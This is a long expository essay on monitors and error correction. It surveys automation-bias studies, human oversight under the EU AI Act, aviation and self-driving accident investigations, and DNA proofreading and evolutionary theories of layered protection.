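A person who reviews one decision at a time doesn't have to stay alert to a quiet display, but the machine's answer can still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

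| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group made mistakes in more than half of those cases. An employer that looked only at accuracy on routine cases would therefore see no reason to prefer experienced reviewers.

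Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice errors on paper ballots that a voting machine prints for them to check. They set up a realistic polling place and altered the machines so that every printout contained an error, and 241 people voted on them. Without prompting, only 40% of participants reviewed their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Both rates rose significantly when people were reminded aloud to check, and when they were given a written list of candidates to vote for. The list in effect gives voters a specification to check the ballot against, which someone who decides in the booth doesn't have.

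Whether people can correct an AI system also depends on who is better at the task. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. That is awkward for human oversight, because organisations have most reason to use AI where it outperforms people. A person could still be useful there by watching for a few specific dangers instead of rechecking every answer.

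Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

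These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the Act postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for the rest to 2 August 2028.

One experiment came close to the situation the law describes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from an AI system that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Each participant saw individual cases, but discrimination shows up mainly across many cases. A monitor that counted outcomes by group might have detected it easily.

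When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately. A second person helps less if both trust the machine for the same reasons. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that when the automation in a flight simulation failed to point out problems, pairs of students missed about as many as students working alone. But those pairs worked together, so separate checks might catch more.

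### Rare failures in the laboratory

The failures that matter most for safety may happen once in an operator's career, but experimenters need failures often enough to count them. Even the more reliable routine in the 1993 study missed about two malfunctions every ten minutes, while an operator in a real control room could work for years before such a miss occurred.

People probably miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles checking luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. This suggests that experiments with frequent failures make human monitors look better than they are.

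Real operators also have more training than volunteers and know that lives may depend on their work. The radiologists in the mammography study had professional training and still followed wrong suggestions, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Researchers can't ethically create a real danger to measure how much the stakes matter, so laboratory results are better for comparing designs, such as systems with and without reminders, than for estimating how often a particular operator would miss a disaster.

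As with testing software, estimating a low failure rate takes many trials. If each participant can face only one surprise, researchers would need 300 participants to all catch it before they could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%.

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, so that managers can measure how many each screener misses. The added images also let screeners see more targets than they otherwise would. Companies could similarly test the people who review AI decisions by mixing known errors in with the real cases. Such tests can measure how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

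## The operating record of aircraft and automated cars

Investigators of a few accidents and near-accidents have worked out what the rule was, what should have caught the rule's errors, and why it didn't. Two other records, one of a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives and one of a fleet of driverless cars, include corrections that worked.

### A low-fuel warning blocked by design

On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London. Each of its four engines draws fuel from its own tank in the inner wing, and a pair of computers tops up those tanks from others around the aircraft. One computer, the master, controls the transfers, while the other stands by to take over if the master's health rating drops below its own.

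Barnett (2007), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, the official British investigation, concluded that the master had probably lost its outputs at 19:34. It could no longer move fuel, and it could no longer send warnings that the fuel wasn't moving. The crew should have received a series of them:

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank feeding engine 1 | Warning the crew should have seen |
|---|---|---|
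| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Centre tank not transferring |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | The same warning again |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Tail tank not transferring |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Outer tanks not transferring |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel |
| 03:28 | 0 | (Engine 1 loses power) |

Twelve minutes later the tank for engine 4 ran dry too. The commander immediately opened the valves that connect the tanks, and that engine recovered within seconds. The aircraft diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines with almost 23 tonnes of fuel on board.

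A separate unit also measured the fuel level and would have sent its own low-fuel signal when the tank held between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate the tank was emptying, that was more than 20 minutes before the engine stopped. But the warning computer was designed to display this signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and the standby one was still sending out fuel quantities. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the level more accurately. If so, the designers reduced the false-alarm term in the risk formula by creating a shared cause, which was a poor trade-off because a false low-fuel warning would only have sent the pilots to a troubleshooting checklist.

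Two more safeguards failed. The standby computer probably didn't take over because earlier faults had lowered its health rating. A processor inside the master computer should have detected the missing low-fuel warning and shut the master down, but errors in that version of the software prevented this.

The pilots also monitored the fuel, bringing up the fuel page six times during the night, never for much more than 12 seconds. The total was correct, but the distribution among the tanks was wrong. To notice that, they would have had to write down the contents of each tank and compare them with the next reading, which no procedure required.

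The crew also had good reason to disregard fault messages from the fuel computers. On this type of aircraft, crews could expect one on about half of all flights, usually because two internal clocks had drifted apart, and a reset normally cleared it. This crew had reset both computers before departure, and when another message appeared shortly after take-off, it looked like one more harmless fault, although it was serious.

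Airbus changed the wiring and software so that the separate low-fuel signal triggers a warning whatever state the fuel computers are in. It also released new software for the fuel computers, after which their fault messages became rare. Barnett pointed out that European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners. The European regulator agreed to work on a new rule. The FAA, which had drafted a low-fuel warning rule in 1987 and withdrawn it in 2002, declined to review the aircraft already in service.

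### A monitor that blanked the instruments

The A340's monitors did not trigger, but a monitor intervened when it shouldn't have on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 approaching Miami on 12 May 1997.

The crew levelled off at 16,000 feet believing that the autothrottle was holding 210 knots, but it was off. The speed fell to about 170 knots, the aircraft stalled, and it rolled steeply left and right while dropping more than 3,000 feet. One passenger suffered serious injuries.

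The computers that drew the main flight displays checked for bad data. If the roll angle, pitch angle or airspeed changed faster than a set limit, the computer reset itself and ran a self-test lasting several seconds. The limit for roll was 40 degrees per second. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators, explains that Flight 903 was in fact rolling faster than that. The main displays disappeared for two or three seconds, leaving the pilots with only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

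In ordinary airline flying, a measured roll rate of 40 degrees per second is much more likely to be an error than a real movement, so the limit probably looked sensible. But an aircraft can easily roll that fast during a stall. The check was therefore most likely to raise a false alarm when one would do the most harm, and an average rate of false alarms per flight hour would not have shown this.

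NTSB (1997) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to keep the speed up and their poor recovery technique. The blank displays didn't cause the stall. However, the investigators also questioned how the A300 indicated to pilots that the autothrottle was off. An amber label appeared and some green lights went out, whereas several other airliners flashed a warning or sounded a tone until the pilot acknowledged it.

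The NTSB asked the FAA to require new display software that would not reset during an upset, and to have airlines warn their A300 pilots about the problem in the meantime. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the available data. They suggest changing the design instead, for example by adding checksums, which are numbers calculated from a message and used to check whether it changed in transit. The computer would then not have to guess based on whether the values looked plausible.

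### Two channels built from one specification

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The cause was how its flight computers handled the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down to prevent this.

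Three units supply the measurement. Two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so both could be wrong in the same way if the aircraft flew slightly sideways. Using the middle of the three values would guard against one bad unit, but not against this shared error. Airbus therefore used the average of the left sensor and one on the right, with an extra rule for sudden errors. If either value strayed too far from the middle one, the computer used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit stayed wrong for more than a second, the computer excluded it for the rest of the flight.

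ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), from Australia's transport safety investigators, found the gap in this rule:

1. A brief false reading, or spike, starts the 1.2-second wait.

2. The spike lasts less than a second, so the computer doesn't exclude the unit.

3. Another spike is present at the moment the wait ends. The computer accepts the next reading without comparing it with the other units.

The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spikes were 50.6 degrees. The computer averaged them to about 26 degrees and moved the elevators 10 degrees to bring the nose down. For 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch. The two dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, and threw most of those not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. If the computer had used the middle value instead of the average, its reading would have stayed at 2.3 degrees.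 The averaging rule was meant to protect against a shared cause of error in two sensors on the same side, but it let a single faulty unit pitch the aircraft down.

Each flight computer had a monitoring channel that repeated the command channel's calculations and compared the results. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against coding mistakes. But both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same gap.

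The monitor eventually reported a fault, but only because the two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments and their results briefly differed. According to the ATSB's full report, control of the elevators then passed to another computer running identical software. The aircraft pitched down again two minutes and 41 seconds after the first dive.

Because of limits on the automatic corrections, the same fault could not have pushed the aircraft into the ground on a landing approach. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only if the angle of attack stays high for two seconds, and the computers exclude a faulty unit after one second. The other correction works only at high speed with the flaps and wheels up.

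Before Airbus redesigned the algorithm, it gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. On 27 December 2008 the same kind of fault appeared on another Qantas A330. The crew followed the procedure and switched off the relevant part of the unit within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. This is weak evidence that the procedure works, because a similar fault in 2006 lasted half an hour without causing a dive.

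### Pilots as the check on one sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. It used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and had no automatic monitor to detect a false reading. The designers expected the pilots to notice any unwanted movement and stop it, if necessary by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail.

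On 29 October 2018 a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* gives the death toll as 189. The Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019 killed another 157 people, according to Malaysiakini.

The official Indonesian account is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). As AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarises it, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also didn't examine what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated by mistake. Based on these assumptions, it had classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". According to the broadcaster DW, the investigators also found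 that maintenance staff had calibrated the sensor improperly and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights.

The false reading activated MCAS and also set off other warnings, including one for a stall, so the error that made the controller act wrongly also made it harder for the pilots to monitor it. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) is about this mismatch. In a summary of the report, the NTSB noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to rely on such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

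A pilot facing one clear fault may be able to respond in three seconds. The safety analysis treated that response time like a component's reliability figure, but nobody had tested whether pilots could achieve it under the conditions in which the aircraft would need them to.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The redesign moved part of the monitoring from the pilots to the software and limited the harm a wrong correction could do.

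### A test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report describes a controller with bad rules and several monitors that Uber had weakened or switched off.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so she was more than 100 metres away, roughly twice the distance it needed to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

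With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, because false alarms had been making the car brake hard. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever the test software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

That left the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone and glanced up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's weak safety assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Experiments had shown that people who watch reliable automation are likely to become complacent. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

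Uber afterwards removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking active, returned to two operators and began monitoring their attention. Until then, it had relied on a human check instead of automatic ones.

### Automatic recovery from a dive

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reverses these roles, with a person as the controller and a computer as the monitor. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014 to protect pilots who become disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

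The system works much like the Simplex architecture. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup controller took over, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the backup rolls the wings level, pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

The timing depends on how much height a recovery needs. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 60 degrees and 300 metres per second, and the backup can pull up at five times the force of gravity. The aircraft follows a curve with a radius of about 2.2 kilometres and loses about 1,100 metres before it is level. It loses another 260 metres for every second of delay. A computer that acted two seconds early would therefore intervene more than 500 metres higher than necessary.

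That would cause many false alarms, because fighter pilots dive toward the ground and fly low on purpose. An unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft, and pilots would soon switch the system off. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first requirement, staying out of the pilot's way the second, and preventing collisions the third. The system waits until almost any attentive pilot would already have pulled up. This leaves little room for error, so the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path must all be accurate.

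*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, three times ordered the student to recover.

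Both of these monitors detected the danger in time, but they could only warn the pilot, who was unconscious. Auto GCAS took over at about the moment of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, it would have fallen that distance in little more than three seconds.

By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. To count a save, someone has to judge that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is easy when the pilot was an unconscious student, and harder when the pilot was merely distracted and might have looked up in time.

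Auto GCAS also has an unusually favourable task. The ground doesn't move, the map exists in advance, and one manoeuvre is right in nearly every case. An automated car has to deal with road users who move unpredictably, and braking is not always the right response.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo runs taxis in several American cities with no human driver on board to take over. It therefore depends on getting the rules right, automatic checks, and correcting the rules when the cars make mistakes.

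Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

This is much better evidence than a list of incidents because it includes the uneventful miles. It still depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to its own routes and conditions. It also can't yet show how the cars compare on deaths, because at the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three over that distance.

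An average can also hide a situation that the rules handle badly. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

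A human driver who misreads a road closure makes one mistake, but automated cars that share the same software rules may all make it. Sharing rules also makes correction more efficient, because one software change can fix the problem in every car, whereas warning one human driver teaches the others very little.

California acted here as a monitor outside the company. It could remove the cars from the roads where they had failed without stopping the whole service, which is a less disruptive safe state than most controllers have.

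Some corrections take longer. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported at the end of November that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Correcting a system in service exposes the public to each fault until somebody finds it and a repair is ready. Waymo's injury record suggests that this exposure has so far done less harm than human driving would have, but people exposed to a known fault may not find that reassuring.

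### What accident reports leave out

Investigators mostly study accidents, and an accident on a monitored system happens only after the monitor has failed. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes and its monitor catches 990. The other ten become accidents, and all ten accident reports describe a monitor that didn't work. If the monitor had caught only 10 mistakes, every report would still describe a monitor that didn't work. Accident reports are therefore good evidence of how monitors fail, but they can't show how often monitors fail.

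When people catch a fault, they often leave little record of it. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. They cut the power to the tail motor, flew on and landed safely. But KNKT found that they didn't record cutting the power in the aircraft's log. Maintenance staff returned the aircraft to service, and because the record was incomplete, the next crew took off with the fault still there.

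In the Learmonth accident, too, the faulty unit had produced the same kind of errors before, in September 2006. It passed its test on the ground and stayed in use. The manufacturers told the ATSB that they would probably not hear of such an event if the unit passed its test afterwards. Under an official notice, A340 crews did not have to log a single fuel-computer failure if a reset cleared it. These practices saved work but removed evidence that could have revealed a pattern.

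Even a thorough investigation can lack the records it needs. The A340's fuel computers each stored only the last eight faults of a flight, so later faults overwrote the first. Barnett could establish how the failure had spread but not what had started it, and both computers passed their tests afterwards.

Correct rules leave even less evidence when they succeed. The Air Force can count the times Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft out of a dive and release the videos, but it can't count the dives that a better rule prevented. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls with differently built software as a backup have apparently had no critical failure in an enormous amount of flying. The software behind the Learmonth dives had no such backup. The Airbus record is among the best evidence for careful design, but almost all of it comes from uneventful flights.

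Dividing by flight hours turns such a record into a rate, though not a precise one. The Learmonth accident was the only known case of its kind in 28 million hours on the A330 and A340. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five million hours to one in a billion. The usual limit for a failure of that severity is one in ten million hours, so the design may have met its target comfortably or missed it by a factor of two.

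## Error prevention and error correction in living cells

Accident investigators can rarely tell how many errors a monitor caught before the one it missed, but biologists can estimate how many errors remain in living cells after each stage of correction. They can disable a stage with a mutation and see how the cells manage without it. They have also worked out what evolution might do to accurate parts once something else corrects their mistakes.

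### Three stages of copying DNA

DNA has two strands, each a chain of units called nucleotides. A nucleotide carries one of four bases, A, C, G or T, and normally every A sits opposite a T and every C opposite a G. Before a cell divides, it pulls the strands apart, and enzymes called DNA polymerases build a new partner for each, using the old strand as the specification.

DNA polymerase closes around each incoming nucleotide, and only a correct base pair fits its pocket well. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*, put the error rate of this selection at about one in 10,000 to 100,000 nucleotides.

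If a wrong nucleotide gets in anyway, the polymerase adds the next one more slowly. The end of the new strand can then peel away from the old one and move to a second site in the enzyme, 3 or 4 nanometres away, which cuts off the last nucleotide. The strand then moves back and copying resumes. This proofreading makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate. Biologists don't fully understand how the strand gets from one site to the other, but accuracy depends on this move. In polymerases from two viruses, mutations in a small loop didn't affect how well the cutting site trimmed single strands, but the enzymes left more errors in the copy because they had become worse at separating the strands.

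In mismatch repair, separate proteins find a remaining mismatched pair, cut out a stretch of the new strand, fill the gap and seal it. The mismatch itself doesn't identify which strand contains the error, so the proteins have to distinguish the new strand from the old one. Changing the old strand to match the new one would make the error permanent.

In *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, Byrnes (2026) follows one human cell division through these stages. The cell has 6.4 billion base pairs, so it must add 12.8 billion nucleotides to copy both strands.

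| Stage | Assumed performance | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the nucleotide | One error in 100,000 | 128,000 |
| Proofreading | Removes 99% of errors | 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | Removes 99.9% of the rest | About 1.3, or 0.6 per daughter cell |

Byrnes rounds the result to one error per cell, which is the low end of the range. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk put the overall rate at one error per 100 million to 10 billion nucleotides, so a cell division could leave between one and about 130 errors.

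In Byrnes's figures, selection and correction each reduce errors by a factor of about 100,000, and neither would be enough alone. If the polymerase picked nucleotides at random, three-quarters of them would be wrong, and the same two stages of correction would still leave about 96,000 errors. In practice, even more would probably remain, because mismatch repair can handle only a limited number of errors, as Byrnes notes.

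The factors can be multiplied here only because each describes the errors that reach its stage. Proofreading works better on some mismatched pairs than on others, so multiplying rates measured separately could understate the overall error rate, as at Sizewell B.

### Checking inside the enzyme and outside it

In most of the polymerases that copy whole genomes, the protein chain that adds nucleotides, and so makes the errors, also proofreads by removing incorrect ones. Proofreading therefore resembles the self-checks that programmers wrote into existing programs. Mismatch repair is closer to a monitor because it uses its own proteins.

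Proofreading uses much less energy than mismatch repair. According to Byrnes, it takes little energy beyond replacing the nucleotide it removes, because it acts before the polymerase adds more nucleotides after the error. Mismatch repair has to remove and rebuild a whole stretch of DNA, and several of its steps consume ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. If each repair replaces 500 nucleotides, mismatch repair would have to replace about 640,000 nucleotides per division with proofreading and 64 million without it. Cells therefore correct most errors by proofreading and use mismatch repair for the few that remain.

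Both checks compare the new strand with the old one, so both miss an error that is already in the old strand. Mismatch repair must therefore happen before the next round of copying. If a mismatch lasts until then, each strand gets a matching partner, and one of the two resulting cells has a mutation with no mismatch left to find.

Proofreading can also fail without stopping the copying. Experiments reported in 1977 showed that AMP, a molecule that builds up when a cell is short of energy, blocked the cutting site but left the polymerase fully active. An engineer would normally want a machine to stop when it loses its check. Byrnes proposes that this failure occurs in obese people and in veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange, and that it helps to cause a blood cancer, but this is still a hypothesis.

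### Is the order of events built in or enforced?

A cell must finish copying its DNA before it divides. In *Checkpoints* (1989), Hartwell and Weinert asked why division doesn't start until the copying is done. Division may be physically impossible before then, or a separate control may hold it back, as a lock keeps a washing machine's door shut until the drum stops.

Their test was to look for a mutation that removes the dependence. If breaking one part lets the second event happen too early, the events themselves didn't require that order, and a separate control, which they called a checkpoint, was enforcing it. Failure to find such a mutation doesn't rule out a checkpoint, because the search may not have been thorough enough.

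The main example came from baker's yeast, whose cells normally stop after copying damaged DNA and before dividing. In *The RAD9 Gene Controls the Cell Cycle Response to DNA Damage* (1988), Weinert and Hartwell tested seven mutants that were unusually sensitive to radiation. They exposed the cells to X-rays and counted the buds in each colony ten hours later, since a cell that had stopped would have produced only two or four. Six mutants stopped normally. The seventh, which lacked a working RAD9 gene, mostly kept dividing.

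| Cells | X-ray dose (kilorads) | Cells that stopped dividing | Cells killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 49% | 52% |
| RAD9 mutant | 2 | 18% | 68% |
| Normal | 8 | 69% | 70% |
| RAD9 mutant | 8 | 46% | 99% |

The share of normal cells that permanently stopped dividing was nearly the same as the share that died. Most of these cells were irradiated at a stage when they had no second copy of the DNA to repair from. Cells with a second copy paused for about an hour per 2 kilorads of radiation, then resumed dividing. Most of the mutants divided several times with broken chromosomes before they died.

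These results did not rule out that RAD9 helped to repair DNA and that the mutants died for lack of repair. To test this, Weinert and Hartwell irradiated RAD9 mutants in a drug that blocks division. Far more of them survived when they were kept in the drug for four hours than when it was washed out at once. Mutants that lacked a repair gene, such as RAD52, gained much less from the same treatment. The RAD9 mutants could evidently repair their DNA if they had time before dividing, so RAD9's role was to stop division.

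The drug protected the cells without detecting damage, by making all of them wait. A design with no monitor could likewise make every cell pause for four hours before every division, but yeast can divide every couple of hours in good conditions, so cells with that rule would soon be outnumbered by their neighbours. A checkpoint delays only damaged cells, roughly in proportion to the damage.

Another experiment used cells with a fault in the gene CDC13, which leaves the ends of the chromosomes incompletely copied when the cells are warm. Macmillan's *The Formulation of the Checkpoint Concept* explains that these cells stop dividing in the warmth and recover when cooled. If they also lack RAD9, they divide a few more times and die. Weinert and Hartwell, in *Cell cycle arrest of cdc mutants and specificity of the RAD9 checkpoint* (1993), later removed RAD9 from 12 mutants that stop at particular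 points in the cycle. Four of them no longer stopped, which shows that this checkpoint guards against a limited set of dangers.

However, nearly half of the RAD9 mutants still stopped dividing at the higher dose. Weinert and Hartwell suggested that the mutation might not have disabled the gene completely, that other checkpoints might exist, or that badly broken chromosomes might physically block division. If the last explanation is right, the order of events is partly built into the process of division and doesn't depend entirely on checkpoints.

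Later research also showed that cells copy their DNA before dividing mainly because the activity of a family of enzymes rises during the cycle. A low level starts copying, and a higher level starts division. Yeast cells that lack these checkpoint genes therefore usually still do things in the right order. So the cell has a simple rule that works nearly every time and a monitor for the exceptions. Normal yeast loses a chromosome only about once in 100,000 divisions, and Weinert and Hartwell noted that a population can become a thousand times less reliable with little effect on its growth. Mammalian cells have a smaller margin. Without the checkpoint that makes sure chromosomes are properly attached before they separate, the cells separate them too early and die.

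### How correction can make parts worse

In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argues that when something catches a part's errors, those errors do less harm, so natural selection does less to keep the part accurate. He calls this the paradox of robustness.

The model has two traits that evolve together. One does a job, and the other protects the organism when that job goes wrong. Frank's example is a receptor, a protein that sends a signal when the right molecule binds to it. Wrong molecules also bind, but they fall off faster, at a rate of 1 + δ versus 1 for right ones. The receptor sends its signal only if the molecule is still attached after a delay τ. A right molecule stays on that long with probability e^(−τ), and a wrong one with probability e^(−(1+δ)τ). If equal numbers of each bind, right signals outnumber wrong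 ones by a factor of e^(δτ).

When δ is 2 and the delay τ is 1, there are 7.4 right signals for every wrong one. Doubling the delay raises the ratio to 55 but lowers the share of right molecules that produce a signal from 37% to 14%. If δ then fell to 1, the ratio would return to 7.4, because the longer delay would only offset the receptor's reduced ability to tell the molecules apart.

Frank assumes that a more discriminating receptor burdens the organism in some way, and that the harm from wrong signals varies with the surroundings. As this harm increases, natural selection lengthens the delay, and the receptor ends up less discriminating than it would have been with a fixed delay. Frank calls this shortfall "maladaptation". The organism as a whole is better off, just as people with glasses may see better than their ancestors did even if their unaided eyesight is worse.

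A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose keeping a part accurate takes x units of resources, the part makes 1/x errors, and each uncorrected error wastes 10,000 units. The total used and wasted is lowest when x is 100.

| Situation | Spending on the part | Errors by the part | Errors after correction | Total cost, without the corrector's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 200 |
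| A corrector catches 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 20 |
| The corrector is then lost | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,010 |

With the corrector, the system becomes ten times better even though the part becomes ten times worse. The system would have improved a hundredfold if the part had stayed as accurate as before, but maintaining that accuracy would no longer be worthwhile. The last row shows that losing the corrector now makes the system five times more costly than it was before it had one. Frank argues that evolution therefore seldom removes a layer of protection once the parts beneath it have decayed, and that organisms accumulate layers.

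Parts can decay in two ways. Selection may favour versions that use fewer resources, as in this calculation, or harmful mutations may build up because selection no longer removes them efficiently. Frank expects the first to matter more, since mutation is usually a weak force. The first mechanism disappears if accuracy takes no extra resources.

### The evidence for Frank's paradox

Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, offers a thought experiment about cancer. Several mechanisms protect the body against tumours, including brakes on cell division and a programme that makes damaged cells kill themselves. If evolution added another, a fault in one of the old ones would do less harm, so such faults would spread through the population. Frank thinks the logic must be right but says it is "challenging to find compelling examples in biology". A researcher would have to show when a protective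 mechanism first appeared and then trace how the parts beneath it declined.

The best example Frank could find is the computer hard drive. Small drives were once expensive, partly because manufacturers had to make them reliable, since a failure meant losing the data. Designers later switched to RAID, which originally stood for "redundant array of inexpensive disks". A controller spreads partly duplicated data over several drives. When one fails, a technician replaces it without turning off the system, and the controller restores the data from the other drives. Individual failures matter less, so designers choose cheaper drives that fail more often.

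Suppose that a good drive has a 1% chance of failing in a year and a cheap one 5%. If two cheap drives hold the same data, it is lost only if the second fails before someone replaces the first. If a replacement takes one day and the failures are independent, the chance of losing the data is about 1 in 73,000 per year, about 700 times better than with one good drive. If nobody notices the first failure all year, the chance rises to 1 in 400, only four times better than with one good drive. A power surge that destroyed both drives would make the duplication useless. The cheap drives are therefore a sensible choice only if someone notices each failure and a good copy survives to restore from.

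In the example, designers responded to costs as Frank's model predicts. They knew about the controller and chose the drives to go with it, so the example isn't evidence that evolution has done the same.

Some biological findings fit part of the theory. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold correctly, including mutated ones that would otherwise misfold. Those mutations can build up unseen, and removing Hsp90 exposes them. This supports the idea that cells come to depend on a protective layer, but it doesn't show the history Frank asks for. In *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* (2023), Michael Levin's group simulated embryos whose cells could move to correct a bad starting arrangement. Selection for a good starting arrangement weakened, while selection for better correction grew stronger. A simulation can show that the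 mechanism works under the simulation's assumptions, but not how often it has mattered in nature.

### Lynch's temporary gain

*Evolutionary layering and the limits to cellular perfection* (Lynch, 2012) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its argument relies on genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is that happen because some individuals leave more offspring by luck. The argument doesn't require accurate parts to use more resources.

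Drift is stronger in small populations, and it overwhelms small advantages. According to Lynch (2015), selection can't sustain an improvement whose advantage is below 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed. This limit is called the drift barrier. In an example from Lynch's lecture slides, a trait improves in steps, and fitness after n steps is 1 − e^(−0.1n), so each step helps less than the one before. With an effective population of 10,000, selection can improve the trait only to about step 76, leaving fitness about 0.05% short of perfect. With a million, it can reach about step 122, and the shortfall is a hundred times smaller.

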